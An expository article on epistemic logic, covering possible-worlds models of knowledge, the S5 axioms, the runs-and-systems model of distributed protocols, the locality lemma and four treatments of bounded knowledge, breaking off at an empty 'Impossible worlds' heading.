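# Possible-worlds models of knowledge in multi-agent systems, and when an agent's knowledge is sound and adequate

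## Knowledge as truth in all possible worlds

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that studies knowledge and belief. Most work in it uses possible-worlds models to describe what an agent knows. An agent is anything that takes in information, such as a person, a computer or a robot. Its information usually leaves several states of affairs open, each called a possible world. The agent knows a fact if the fact is true in all of these worlds.

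*A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of the textbook by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, illustrates the definition with someone who is walking through San Francisco in sunshine and has no news of London. It is sunny in San Francisco in every world the walker considers possible, so the walker knows that it is sunny there. It is sunny in London in some of these worlds and rainy in others, so the walker does not know the weather there. If a reliable source then reports sun in London, the walker rules out the worlds where it is raining there and now also knows that it is sunny in London.

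Computer scientists use such models to reason about networks of machines, and economists use them to reason about games. In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Moses and Shamo (2013) extended them to people who supervise complex equipment, and asked when an operator knows enough to do the job. They proposed two tests. Soundness requires that everything the model lists as the operator's knowledge be true. Adequacy also requires that the operator always recognise when the equipment is in an unacceptable state.

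### Origins

Medieval logicians discussed the link between knowing something and its being true, and in 1387 the English philosopher Ralph Strode set out a general system of rules for reasoning about knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) dates the modern subject to a 1951 work by the philosopher G.H. von Wright. Jaakko Hintikka gave the possible-worlds interpretation of knowledge in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann gave an equivalent account for a different purpose. In his account, each person's information divides the set of worlds into cells, and the person cannot tell apart the worlds within a cell.

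Computer scientists came to the idea through the design of communication protocols. A processor in a network can act only on its local information, so protocol designers talk about what each processor "knows". For example, once the sender has the acknowledgement, it knows that the packet arrived and can discard its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, observed that formal proofs about protocols left out this talk of knowledge and were harder to follow as a result. They gave "knows" an exact meaning by treating processors as the agents and the possible situations of the network as the worlds. Their paper, which first appeared at a conference in 1984, won the 1997 Gödel Prize and the 2009 Dijkstra Prize, according to *Joe Halpern (1953-2026)* (2026), an obituary on the blog Computational Complexity.

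In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, a textbook first published in 1995, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (2003) brought eight years of this work into one framework. Their opening chapter, *Introduction and Overview*, remarks that philosophers had tended to consider a single knower, whereas a conversation, a negotiation or a network protocol depends on interaction among several agents. *A Renaissance Man* (Cornell Daily Sun, 2026) reports that Halpern described himself at a talk in Princeton as a mathematician by training who called himself a computer scientist and was addressing economists on a subject studied mainly by philosophers.

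### A warning light and three worlds

Moses and Shamo use the example of a car with an indicator light for low brake fluid. Suppose the car can be in one of three worlds.

- In the *normal* world the fluid level is fine and the light is off.
- In the *warning* world the fluid is low and the light is on.
- In the *silent-fault* world the fluid is low, but the light is faulty and therefore off.

The light is the only thing the driver sees that bears on the question, so the driver cannot distinguish two worlds in which the light looks the same.

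| Actual world | Worlds open to the driver | The driver knows | The driver does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, silent-fault | The light is off; if the fluid is low, the light is faulty | Whether the fluid is low; whether the light works |
| Warning | Warning | The light is on and works; the fluid is low | (nothing remains open) |
| Silent-fault | Normal, silent-fault | The light is off; if the fluid is low, the light is faulty | Whether the fluid is low; whether the light works |

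In the first row, the fluid is fine and the light works, so the light is correctly off. Surprisingly, the driver still does not know that the fluid is fine, because they cannot rule out the silent-fault world, where the fluid is low. The model contains no probabilities, so it makes no difference whether the fault occurs in one car in ten or one in ten million. Knowledge in this sense requires information that excludes every possibility of error, which is much more than most people expect in ordinary conversation.

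Whether a driver counts as knowing something also depends on which worlds the analyst includes in the model. If the analyst leaves out the silent-fault world, which amounts to assuming a perfectly reliable light, a driver who sees no light knows that the fluid is above the critical level, even though the car, the dashboard and the driver are unchanged. As Moses and Shamo point out, the driver still cannot tell whether the fluid is slowly leaking, because a leak that has not yet reached the critical level leaves the light off. Much of the work in applying the framework is therefore deciding what can happen, and carelessly omitting a world can lead the analyst to attribute too much knowledge to an agent.

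In the silent-fault world, the driver knows exactly what a driver in the normal world knows. Many real drivers would also feel sure that the brakes were fine. The definition does not count that conviction as knowledge, since it is false, and the model has no other way to represent it.

### Notation, and a second agent

For an agent i and a statement φ, the formula K_i φ means "agent i knows φ". The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and ⇒ stand for "not", "and", "or" and "implies". Write w ~_i v when agent i cannot distinguish world w from world v. The definition of knowledge is then:

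K_i φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v such that w ~_i v.

A formula is thus true or false at a particular world. The driver knows at the warning world that the fluid is low, but does not know it at the silent-fault world. Possibility is the dual of knowledge, so agent i considers φ possible when i does not know that φ is false, written ¬K_i ¬φ.

Because K_i φ is itself a statement, another K can go in front of it, and this lets the model describe what agents know about one another. Add a mechanic who has looked into the fluid reservoir but cannot see the dashboard. The mechanic can tell the normal world from the other two, but cannot tell the warning world from the silent-fault world. Let d be the driver, m the mechanic and p the statement that the fluid is low. At the silent-fault world:

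- K_m p ∧ ¬K_d p. The mechanic knows that the fluid is low and the driver does not.
- K_d (K_m p ∨ K_m ¬p). The driver knows that the mechanic knows whether the fluid is low, since the mechanic has the answer in both of the worlds open to the driver.
- ¬K_m K_d p ∧ ¬K_m ¬K_d p. The mechanic does not know whether the driver knows, because the light may or may not be on.

*A Model for Knowledge* contains a structure of the same shape, with the weather in place of the brake fluid. The paper also explains why a model has to keep worlds that an agent has ruled out. At the normal world, the driver can rule out the warning world because the light is off. But the driver considers the silent-fault world possible, and there the mechanic would consider the warning world possible. Deleting the warning world would therefore misrepresent what the driver knows about the mechanic.

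### The S5 axioms

If "indistinguishable" means "the agent has the same information in both", then ~_i is an equivalence relation, which means it is reflexive (every world is indistinguishable from itself), symmetric (if w ~_i v, then v ~_i w) and transitive (if w ~_i v and v ~_i u, then w ~_i u). It therefore sorts the worlds into separate groups. The driver's groups are {normal, silent-fault} and {warning}.

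Five principles of knowledge follow. Logicians call the system they form S5, a name with only historical meaning.

| Principle | In symbols | Property of ~_i that yields it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (the knowledge axiom) | K_i φ ⇒ φ | Reflexive |
| Closure under consequence | (K_i φ ∧ K_i(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ K_i ψ | None needed |
| Positive introspection | K_i φ ⇒ K_i K_i φ | Transitive |
| Negative introspection | ¬K_i φ ⇒ K_i ¬K_i φ | Symmetric and transitive |
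| Necessitation | If φ is true at every world of the model, so is K_i φ | None needed |

An agent can know only what is true. The accessibility relation is reflexive, so the actual world is always among the worlds the agent considers possible, and a fact that holds in all of those worlds also holds in the actual one. Philosophers commonly treat this truth axiom as the main difference between knowledge and belief, since a person can believe something false but cannot know it.

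**Closure under consequence.** If φ and "φ implies ψ" both hold in every open world, then ψ holds in every open world too. The driver who sees no light knows that the light is off, and knows that if it is off then either the fluid is fine or the light is faulty. So the driver knows that either the fluid is fine or the light is faulty.

**Positive introspection.** Suppose the agent knows φ at w. Let v be any world open from w, and u any world open from v. By transitivity, u is also open from w, so φ is true at u. Since this holds for every such u, the agent knows φ at v. Since that holds for every such v, the agent knows at w that it knows φ.

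**Negative introspection** means that an agent that does not know φ knows that it does not know φ. Suppose the agent does not know φ at w. Then φ is false at some world u open from w. Let v be any world open from w. By symmetry w is open from v, so by transitivity u is also open from v, and the agent does not know φ at v. This holds for every world open from w, so the agent knows at w that it does not know φ. For example, the driver who sees no light knows that they do not know whether the fluid is low.

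Under the necessitation rule, an agent knows every φ that is true throughout the model. The rule does not imply that an agent knows φ whenever φ is true. In the silent-fault world, for example, the fluid is low and the driver does not know it. But "if the fluid is low and the light is off, the light is faulty" holds in all three worlds, so the driver always knows it. The driver would still know it if the light were taped over and all three worlds looked alike. Halpern and Moses noted that even agents who cannot tell any worlds apart know every fact that holds throughout the system.

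Certain properties of the relation guarantee certain axioms, and the axioms in turn require those properties if they are to hold however one assigns facts to worlds. The knowledge axiom requires the relation to be reflexive, and positive introspection requires it to be transitive. Negative introspection requires that any two worlds open from the same world be open from each other, which is a weaker condition than symmetry and transitivity together. A reflexive relation that meets this condition is also symmetric and transitive, so anyone who accepts both the knowledge axiom and negative introspection has to accept an equivalence relation. Closure and necessitation hold whatever the relation, because they follow from defining knowledge as truth in every open world. Together they make every agent a perfect reasoner, a feature called logical omniscience.

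Philosophers have disputed the introspection axioms, and the dispute depends on what it means for a world to be open. Hintikka accepted positive introspection and rejected negative introspection. On his reading, a world is open to an agent if the agent knows at least as much there as it does now. This relation is not symmetric, because a world where the agent has learned something more is open from its present world, but the present world is not open from that one. Timothy Williamson has argued that positive introspection also fails for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observation. If the agent is a processor, and a world is open when the processor's memory has the same contents there, the relation is symmetric and transitive by construction, and these objections largely do not apply.

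They have much more force for people. A driver at the silent-fault world may be convinced that she knows the fluid is fine. She does not know it, because it is false, and by negative introspection she knows that she does not know it. If people believe whatever they know, she then believes both that she knows it and that she does not, so her beliefs are inconsistent. The logician Frans Voorbraak proved in 1993 that, in general, an agent never wrongly thinks that it knows something if it satisfies negative introspection, believes whatever it knows, and has consistent beliefs. Real drivers often make this mistake, and Moses and Shamo gave false knowledge of this sort as one reason for adding a second notion of knowledge for human operators.

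### Knowledge that an analyst ascribes

The S5 axioms look more reasonable once it is clear that an outside analyst does the reasoning, not the agent. The analyst lists the worlds, finds those in which the agent has the same information, and takes the agent to know whatever is true in all of them. Halpern and Moses were explicit that their definition ascribes knowledge to a processor that may not be aware of it and has performed no computation to obtain it. For example, the sender in a network may store only a mark for "acknowledgement received". If the packet arrived in every possible situation in which that mark is present, the sender knows that the packet arrived.

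Halpern and Moses thought that a narrower definition, under which a processor knows a fact only if the fact appears in a designated part of its storage, would suit some applications. The broader definition is useful because it sets an upper limit on what an agent can work out from its information. If that information does not settle a question, better reasoning will not settle it either. For example, if a driver who sees no light does not know the fluid level in this sense, training the driver to reason better about the light will not help. The car needs a more reliable light or a second gauge.

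An agent may know something in the possible-worlds sense and still fail to use it. *A Model for Knowledge* discusses a puzzle in which children can see mud on one another's foreheads but not on their own. Their father announces that at least one forehead is muddy and asks whether any child knows the state of his or her own. A child who sees only clean foreheads has enough information to conclude that his or her own is muddy, and so knows it in this sense, but will still answer no without drawing the inference. Halpern and Moses concluded that when knowledge has to match what an agent can actually do, its definition must take the agent's computing power into account.

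## Runs, points and local states

The three brake-fluid worlds leave out time, so they cannot represent fluid that drains over a week, or a driver who learns at noon something they did not know that morning. Halpern and Moses therefore used a model in which a system has many possible histories, and each moment of each history counts as a possible world. Fagin and colleagues later put the model into the form described here.

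### The parts of the model

At any instant each agent is in a *local state*, which contains all the information the agent has. The driver's local state could be as small as "light on" or "light off". Fagin and colleagues suggest that a poker player's could consist of the cards in hand, the bets so far, any other cards the player has seen, and perhaps some information about the opponents, such as that Alice likes to bluff. The definition doesn't limit what a local state may contain, so the modeler has to decide which details matter. This tends to be harder when the agents are people than when they are computer processes.

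Some relevant facts may be in no agent's local state, such as the level of the fluid or the fact that a message is still in transit. The model assigns them to the *environment*, which covers everything relevant apart from the agents and has a state of its own. A *global state* of a system with n agents lists the environment's state, s_e, and then each agent's local state, s_1 to s_n:

(s_e, s_1, …, s_n).

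In the silent-fault world, for example, the environment's state is "fluid low, light faulty" and the driver's local state is "light off".

Time takes the values 0, 1, 2 and so on. A *run* r is a function from times to global states, so it describes one complete possible history. The global state at time m is r(m), and agent i's local state at that time is r_i(m). Round m is the interval between time m − 1 and time m. The clock is external to the system, and the agents need not be able to read it. Its ticks need not measure seconds, and in a model of poker one tick could be one bet. If a process stops, the run repeats its last global state forever.

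A *system* is a non-empty set of runs. A *point* is a pair (r, m) of a run and a time, and points serve as possible worlds. To say what is true at a point, the analyst chooses some basic facts, such as "the fluid is low", and an *interpretation* π that makes each fact true or false at every point. The analyst adds π to the system, and the agents need not have access to it.

Two points are *indistinguishable* to agent i if i has the same local state at both:

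(r, m) ~_i (r′, m′) if and only if r_i(m) = r′_i(m′).

The definition of knowledge then carries over from worlds to points:

K_i φ is true at (r, m) if and only if φ is true at every point (r′, m′) of the system such that (r, m) ~_i (r′, m′).

The two points may lie in different runs, so that the agent cannot tell which run it is in, or at different times in the same run, so that it cannot tell what time it is. Having the same local state is an equivalence relation, so all the S5 axioms hold. A formula is *valid in the system* if it is true at every point of every run.

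### One message, two runs

Suppose a sender transmits a single message to a receiver in round 1, over a line that either delivers it within that round or loses it. The system has two runs. The line delivers the message in run D and loses it in run L. The sender's local state is "ready" at time 0 and "sent" from time 1 on. The receiver's local state is "empty" until it has the message and "holding" from then on. Neither agent has a clock.

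| Points | Sender's state | Receiver's state | What the sender knows | What the receiver knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and L at time 0 | Ready | Empty | It has not sent the message, so the message has not arrived | The message has not arrived; it does not know whether the sender has sent it |
| D from time 1 on | Sent | Holding | It has sent the message; it does not know whether the message has arrived | The sender sent the message, the message has arrived, and the sender does not know this |
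| L from time 1 on | Sent | Empty | Exactly what it knows in D | Exactly what it knows at time 0 |

One can check an entry by listing the points at which the agent has the local state in question. The sender is in the state "sent" at every point of both runs from time 1 on. The message has arrived at those points in D but not in L, so the sender does not know whether it has arrived. The receiver is in the state "empty" at time 0 of D and at all times of L. The sender has already transmitted at some of these points but not at others, so a receiver with no message cannot tell a lost message from one that is still to come.

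Fagin and colleagues analyse a protocol in which the sender transmits one bit, repeating it every round until it receives an acknowledgement. Once the receiver has the bit, it sends an acknowledgement in every round from then on. When one gets through, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit. The receiver never knows that the sender has the acknowledgement, because even if the sender seems to have stopped sending, the line could have lost several messages in a row. Acknowledging the acknowledgement would only move the uncertainty back to the sender. Halpern and Moses traced the impossibility of coordinating an attack by unreliable messenger to this regress.

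### The set of runs contains the assumptions

Deleting run L amounts to assuming a perfectly reliable line. The sender still goes from "ready" to "sent" and receives nothing in reply. But at every point where the sender is in the state "sent", the message has now arrived, so the sender knows that it has arrived. The state "empty" now occurs only at time 0 of D, so a receiver without a message now knows that the sender has not sent it yet.

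Adding a run can take away an agent's knowledge. If we put L back and add a run in which an intruder plants a copy of the message before the sender has sent anything, the receiver is in the state "holding" at some points where the sender has sent nothing. In run D, where the message is genuine, the receiver therefore no longer knows that it came from the sender.

As in the brake light example, only the analyst's assumptions have changed, and these determine which runs the model includes. Halpern and Moses treat other properties the same way. For example, clocks agree to within δ if their readings differ by at most δ at every point of every run.

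A convention between agents also restricts the set of runs by excluding those that break it. One of Fagin and colleagues' examples is a database that receives true statements about an unchanging world. If the statements can come in any order, the database knows exactly what follows logically from the ones it has received. Now suppose the convention is that if a certain fact p is true, the database receives p first. If the first statement to arrive is some other fact q, the database knows that p is false, although nobody has mentioned p.

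Lomuscio, van der Meyden and Ryan, in *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems*, consider a card game in which each player's hand comes from a separate deck. Every combination of hands is possible, so a player's own cards give no information about anyone else's. If all the hands come from one deck, no global state has two players holding the ace of spades, so the player who holds it knows that nobody else does.

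Some assumptions are hard to notice until a proof depends on them. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, in *What Can Machines Know?*, discuss two robots, Alice and Bob, and a fact p about their surroundings. They ask whether Alice can be in the following state of knowledge: she does not know whether p is true, but she knows that Bob knows p if it is true, and that he does not know p to be false if it is false. In symbols,

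¬K_A p ∧ ¬K_A ¬p ∧ K_A((p ∧ K_B p) ∨ (¬p ∧ ¬K_B ¬p)).

The S5 axioms allow this, but there is an argument that it can never happen. Suppose p is false. Bob could then truthfully tell Alice that he does not know p, and Alice would conclude that p is false, since Bob would have known p if it were true. But before the message neither robot had any information that p was false, and they cannot learn a fact about nature just by talking to each other. So p must be true. The same argument applies in every situation where Alice has the same information, so she knows p, which contradicts the starting point.

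Yet the sender in runs D and L reaches this state if p is the statement "the line is working". From time 1 on, the sender does not know whether the line works. If the line works, the receiver has the message and knows that the line works, but if it is dead, the receiver cannot rule out that it works and the message is still on its way. The impossibility argument fails here because it assumes that the truth of p does not affect whether messages get through, whereas Bob could not tell Alice anything over a dead line. The argument also assumes that the robots never forget. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi showed that under assumptions of this kind knowledge obeys axioms beyond S5, and that S5 again describes knowledge completely if the robots can forget or if their surroundings can affect communication.

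### How much of its history an agent can use

The analyst also has to decide how much of an agent's history to include in its local state. Halpern and Moses present this as a choice of *view*. A processor's history consists of its initial state, the messages it has sent and received, in order, and its clock readings if it has a clock. Its view can be any function of this history, so points with the same history must give the same view, but points with different histories may also give the same view. In the later formulation, the view the analyst chooses is the local state.

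- Under the *complete-history* view, the processor can use its entire history.
- Under the *current-state* view, it can use only the internal state it is in now. If two different sequences of messages lead to the same internal state, the processor can no longer tell which of them it received.
- Under a *single* view, which is the same at every point, it makes no distinctions and knows only the facts that are valid in the system. The sender in the example would not even know whether it had sent the message.

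Views between these extremes are possible too, such as the contents of a processor's memory or the position it has reached in its program.

The complete-history view suits impossibility proofs because it separates as many points as possible. A processor considers no more points possible under this view than under any other, so it knows at least as many basic facts. If an action requires a basic fact that the processor does not know even with its complete history, the processor cannot perform the action, however it uses its memory. But it may know less about other agents' ignorance. Under the single view, for example, the receiver knows that the sender does not know whether it has sent the message, but under the complete-history view the sender does know, so the receiver cannot know that it doesn't.

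To show that a task is possible, showing that a small view is enough is more useful, since this may lead to an efficient protocol. Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues (2025) apply the framework in this way in *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange*, where n agents, up to t of which may crash, must all settle on the same value in the same round. The fastest known protocols come from analysing agents that send one another everything they know in every round, which makes their states grow exponentially. Alpturer and colleagues instead fixed smaller messages in advance and used the agents' knowledge to work out the earliest time they could decide.

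In a standard protocol called FloodSet, each agent passes on only the set of starting values it has heard of. In textbook versions, agents wait until time t + 1 to decide, but Alpturer and colleagues found that they can decide at time t + 1 or n − 1, whichever is earlier. This saves a round when t = n − 1. They also studied a version whose agents count the messages they receive. Storing the counts from every round instead of only the latest never let these agents decide sooner. Their own protocol, SendWaste, uses messages of constant size and finishes at most one round after the best protocol with no limit on message size.

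### Synchrony and perfect recall

A system is *synchronous* if every agent always knows the time. Formally, if (r, m) ~_i (r′, m′) for any agent i, then m = m′.

The system with runs D and L is not synchronous, since the receiver's state "empty" occurs at several times. Suppose each agent's local state now includes a clock reading. At time 1 of run L, the receiver has no message and its clock reads 1. This local state occurs nowhere in D, so the receiver knows that the sender sent a message and that the line lost it. It can learn this from receiving nothing only because the sender transmits in round 1 of every run. If the system also contained a run in which the sender never transmits, a receiver with no message would again not know whether one was sent.

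In an *asynchronous* system, processes may pause for any length of time and messages may take any length of time to arrive. Nataf and Moses (2026), in *Communication Requirements for Linearizable Registers*, studied what processes in such a system can learn about the order of events, assuming that each local state contains the process's complete history. The past of a process at a given moment is everything linked to that moment by a chain of messages, each of which arrives before its receiver sends the next. Nataf and Moses proved that delaying everything outside this past by any amount gives another possible run, in which every process goes through the same local states in the same order. An event outside the past that came before the chosen moment in the original run may come after it in the new one. Because no process can distinguish the two runs, the processes cannot know which came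 first without a chain of messages.

Nataf and Moses applied the theorem to registers, which are shared values that several processes read and write. A register is *linearizable* if each read or write appears to happen at a single instant, in an order consistent with real time. They concluded that for such a register to survive f crashes, a process must exchange messages, there and back, with a group of more than f processes before completing a read or a write. Much of this traffic carries no data and serves only to order the operations.

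An agent has *perfect recall* if its local state always encodes the sequence of local states it has been through. Fagin and colleagues list the agent's local states so far in a run without immediate repetitions, because an agent without a clock cannot notice time passing while its state stays the same. Perfect recall requires that whenever (r, m) ~_i (r′, m′), the agent's sequence is the same at both points. The sender and receiver in the example both satisfy this condition. A receiver that deleted the message after reading it and returned to "empty" would not, and it would no longer know that the message had arrived.

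Even with perfect recall, an agent can stop knowing something, because the fact may stop being true. An agent with a clock knows at time 0 that it is time 0, and cannot know this at time 1. An agent may also know that it does not know p, and then learn p. But an agent with perfect recall never loses knowledge of *stable* facts, which remain true once they are true, such as "the message has arrived". Perfect recall requires enough memory for at least as many local states as there are sequences the agent could go through, which is rarely realistic over long periods.

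### The locality lemma

Checking every indistinguishable point is laborious in a large system, but local facts often provide a shortcut. A fact ψ is *local* to agent i if i's local state determines whether ψ is true, so that ψ has the same truth value at any two points that i cannot distinguish. For example, "the receiver is holding the message" is local to the receiver, while "the line is working" is local to neither agent.

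**Lemma.** If ψ is local to agent i and ψ ⇒ φ is valid in the system, then so is ψ ⇒ K_i φ.

*Proof.* Let (r, m) be a point at which ψ is true, and let (r′, m′) be any point that i cannot distinguish from it. Agent i has the same local state at both, and ψ is local to i, so ψ is true at (r′, m′). Since ψ ⇒ φ is valid, φ is true at (r′, m′) too. This holds for every such point (r′, m′), so K_i φ is true at (r, m). ∎

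For example, in the system with runs D and L, the sender has sent the message whenever the receiver holds it, so a receiver that holds the message knows that the sender sent it. Both conditions of the lemma are needed. If the system includes a run with an intruder, the receiver can hold a message that the sender never sent, so the implication is not valid and the receiver no longer knows that the sender sent the message. "The line is working and the sender has transmitted" implies that the message has arrived, but the sender does not know that it has arrived, because the statement about the line is not local to the sender.

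Facts about what an agent is about to do are often useful local facts. If a processor follows a deterministic protocol, its local state determines its next action. Suppose a designer requires the sender to keep its copy of a message until the message has arrived. "The sender is about to discard its copy" is then a local fact that implies arrival, so by the lemma the sender must know that the message has arrived whenever it is about to discard its copy. In the two-run system the sender never knows this, so no deterministic protocol there can meet the requirement and still have the sender discard its copy at some point. Halpern and Moses used the same step to show that a general who attacks under a correct joint plan knows that the other general is attacking.

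The converse of the lemma also holds. If agent i knows φ at some point, then K_i φ is true there. K_i φ is local to i, since it depends only on i's local state, and by the knowledge axiom it implies φ throughout the system. So an agent knows φ at a point exactly when some fact local to the agent is true there and implies φ throughout the system. Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Su (2002), in *Modal Logics with a Linear Hierarchy of Local Propositional Quantifiers*, use this equivalence to define K_i in a logic with quantifiers for "some local fact" and "every local fact".

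Taking φ to be ψ shows that a fact is local to agent i exactly when its truth always implies that i knows it. Halpern and O'Neill use this test to define secrecy in *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems*. Agent i keeps total secrecy from agent j if j never knows any fact local to i, except facts that are valid in the system and so give j no information.

*Knowledge and the Logic of Local Propositions* (1998), by Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Moses, introduced the logic of local facts, which can express common and distributed knowledge as well as the knowledge of single agents. However, Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Su report that no algorithm can decide in general whether a formula of the logic is satisfiable once there are two agents with independent information. They proved that the problem becomes decidable if the agents form a single chain in which each has all the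 information of the one below, as with levels of security clearance.

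## Four ways to represent bounded knowledge

An agent that knows some facts in the possible-worlds sense also knows everything that follows from them. This property is called logical omniscience. More precisely, let Γ be a set of formulas, and suppose that, in every system, φ is true at every point where all the formulas in Γ are true. If agent i knows every formula in Γ, then i knows φ. In particular, i knows every logical truth, because Γ can be empty.

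The proof uses only the truth clause for K_i. Suppose K_i γ is true at (r, m) for every γ in Γ. Then every γ is true at every point that i cannot distinguish from (r, m). Since Γ implies φ, φ is also true at those points, so K_i φ is true at (r, m). ∎ The proof does not depend on the length of the derivation from Γ to φ, so the agent knows remote consequences as well as immediate ones.

Closure under consequence is the best-known closure property, but *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) also lists closure under equivalence, conjunction and disjunction. Closure under disjunction implies that a driver who knows that the warning light is off also knows that "the light is off or the camshaft is cracked", even if the driver has never heard of a camshaft.

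In *Belief and Incompleteness*, Kurt Konolige uses chess to illustrate the problem. Two computer agents are about to play. When the second says it knows the rules, the first points out that it must then know whether White can force a win. The second agrees, and they see no reason to play. Chess is finite, so its rules settle the question, but no computer could search the whole game tree. The agents wrongly assume that whoever knows the rules knows all their consequences. Moses and Shamo credit Konolige with a shorter version, in which people capable of unlimited reasoning would know the outcome of a match right after the first move. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) quotes Alan Turing, who thought the same assumption very useful in many circumstances, but false.

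An encryption example can illustrate each of the remedies. Bob publishes an encryption key containing a number N, the product of two large primes that he keeps secret. Anyone can use the key to encrypt a message to him, but decrypting one is practical only with the primes. Alice picks a random number hundreds of digits long, encrypts it and sends it to Bob. Eve intercepts the encrypted number, c. Let p be the statement "Alice's number is even", and suppose p is true.

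Only one number produces c when encrypted with Bob's key, so Alice's number is the same at every point where Eve's local state contains the key and c. K_E p is therefore true, meaning that Eve knows the number is even. She has enough information to work this out but not enough computing power, because trying every candidate or finding the primes would take far too long. Aaronson notes that multiplying two d-digit numbers by the school method takes about d² steps, while the fastest known way to factor a d-digit number on an ordinary computer takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of d.

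K̂_i φ ("K-hat") means that agent i knows φ in a bounded sense that allows for limited reasoning. Many authors call K_i *implicit* knowledge and K̂_i *explicit* knowledge. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four ways of defining explicit knowledge.

### Lists of known formulas

In the most direct method, the analyst lists the formulas that the agent knows at each world. K̂_i φ is true at a world if and only if φ is on the list for that world. Eve's list contains "the encrypted message is c" but not p, so she does not know p in the bounded sense. The list need not satisfy any logical rules. It may contain "φ and ψ" but not φ, and it may include falsehoods or contradictions.

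In Konolige's deduction model, from 1986, an agent has base facts and inference rules, and the list of what it knows contains whatever it can derive from the facts with the rules. The rules must never lead from truths to a falsehood, but they may be too weak to yield every consequence of the facts. Suppose Eve and Bob both have the encrypted message c as a base fact, and both have the rule "from an encrypted message and the secret key that opens it, derive the message". Bob also has the secret key, so he can derive Alice's number. Eve cannot apply the rule because she lacks the key.

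Konolige's agents are limited by which rules they have, not by how long they take to apply them. An agent knows any fact its rules can derive, even if the shortest derivation has a billion steps. So a chess player whose rules were strong enough to search the whole game tree would again know whether White can force a win.

### Awareness

In 1988 Fagin and Halpern proposed that to know a fact explicitly, an agent must also be aware of it. The analyst gives each agent a set of formulas at each world, and A_i φ ("i is aware of φ") is true if φ is in the set. The definition of bounded knowledge is then

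K̂_i φ if and only if K_i φ ∧ A_i φ.

The model gives the correct result for Eve if the analyst leaves p out of her awareness set. K_E p is still true, but A_E p is false.

Whether that is a natural choice depends on what "aware" means. Economists usually suppose that an agent lacks certain basic concepts and is unaware of exactly the formulas that mention them. Such agents still reason perfectly within their own vocabulary, because anyone aware of "φ implies ψ" is also aware of ψ. This reading suits the driver who has never heard of a camshaft, but not Eve, who understands what an even number is. It makes her aware of p, so the definition wrongly implies that she knows p. To represent Eve, we have to take "aware of p" to mean something like "has worked out whether p".

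Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness*, object that the definition fails even for missing concepts. In their example, two students have to say whether an angle in a diagram is 30 degrees. Both have learned the theorems that settle the answer, so both know it implicitly. One student does not have in mind the theorem that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles, so cannot complete the proof. But this student is aware of the statement "the angle is 30 degrees" because the question contains it, so by Fagin and Halpern's definition the student knows the answer explicitly.

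In Kubono and Tojo's solution, an agent cannot tell two worlds apart if they differ only in facts of which the agent is unaware. The second student cannot distinguish the actual world from one where the missing step of the proof is false, and cannot distinguish that world from one where the angle is not 30 degrees. Explicit knowledge now requires truth at every world reachable through a chain of worlds that the agent cannot tell apart, so the student does not know the answer. This works only because Kubono and Tojo do not build Euclidean geometry into their logic, so it allows worlds where a step of the proof is false.

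Fagin and Halpern also did not specify where the awareness set comes from. Lorini and Song (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, compute the set from the agent's belief base, so the analyst does not have to stipulate it separately.

### Algorithmic knowledge

Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, proposed in 1994 that an agent knows a fact explicitly if it can compute that it knows it. They split agent i's local state into a pair (A, ℓ), where A is an algorithm and ℓ is the agent's data. Given a formula φ and the data, A returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The definition is

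K̂_i φ is true at (r, m) if and only if A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes", where r_i(m) = (A, ℓ).

"No" means that the agent does not know φ, which is different from knowing that φ is false. "?" means that the agent cannot compute whether it knows φ. With either output, the agent lacks bounded knowledge of φ.

The algorithm belongs in the local state because having an algorithm involves knowing when to use it. If one program always returns "Yes" and another always returns "No", one of them gives the right answer about whether Eve knows p. She can easily run both, but this doesn't help her unless she knows which one to trust. Including the algorithm in the local state determines which one the agent uses at that point. The agent may have a different algorithm later, such as after learning a better method.

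Bob's algorithm decrypts c and returns "Yes" for p, while Eve's returns "?". The analyst can count Bob's secret key as part of his data or as part of his algorithm. Bob may be fairly sure what information Eve has but still wonder whether she can break the code. The model represents this doubt as ordinary uncertainty about her local state. At some points Bob considers possible, Eve's algorithm returns "Yes" for p, and at others it returns "?".

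Blackjack players can differ in both parts of the local state, the data and the algorithm. A novice's data may consist only of the cards now on view, while an expert's also includes cards from earlier rounds. The expert also has a better algorithm for deciding whether to draw, so two players with the same data may have different explicit knowledge. Halpern and colleagues note that the odds are against a naive player but favor a sufficiently skilled card counter.

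They also argue that protocol designers often have algorithmic knowledge in mind. A designer may say that the sender stops transmitting once it knows that the message has arrived. Suppose the sender receives a message from a third process that could not have been sent unless the original message had arrived. The sender then knows of the arrival in the possible-worlds sense, but it keeps transmitting until it receives the acknowledgement, because that is the only thing it tests for.

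The algorithm has to finish within one round. If a calculation takes longer, the analyst spreads it over several local states. In the step logic of Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis, for example, the local state holds the formulas deduced so far, and each time step adds more. A chess player modelled this way knows the rules at the start but would learn whether White can force a win only after an astronomical number of steps.

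Since the algorithm and its data are in the local state, K̂_i φ is a local fact, so the agent knows, in the possible-worlds sense, whether it has bounded knowledge of φ. But the algorithm can return "Yes" for something false, so the definition describes belief. It describes knowledge if the algorithm is *sound*, meaning that its definite answers are always right about what the agent knows in the possible-worlds sense. In that case K̂_i φ is equivalent to K_i φ ∧ A_i φ, if A_i φ ("agent i is aware of φ") means that the algorithm gives a definite answer about φ.

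### Impossible worlds

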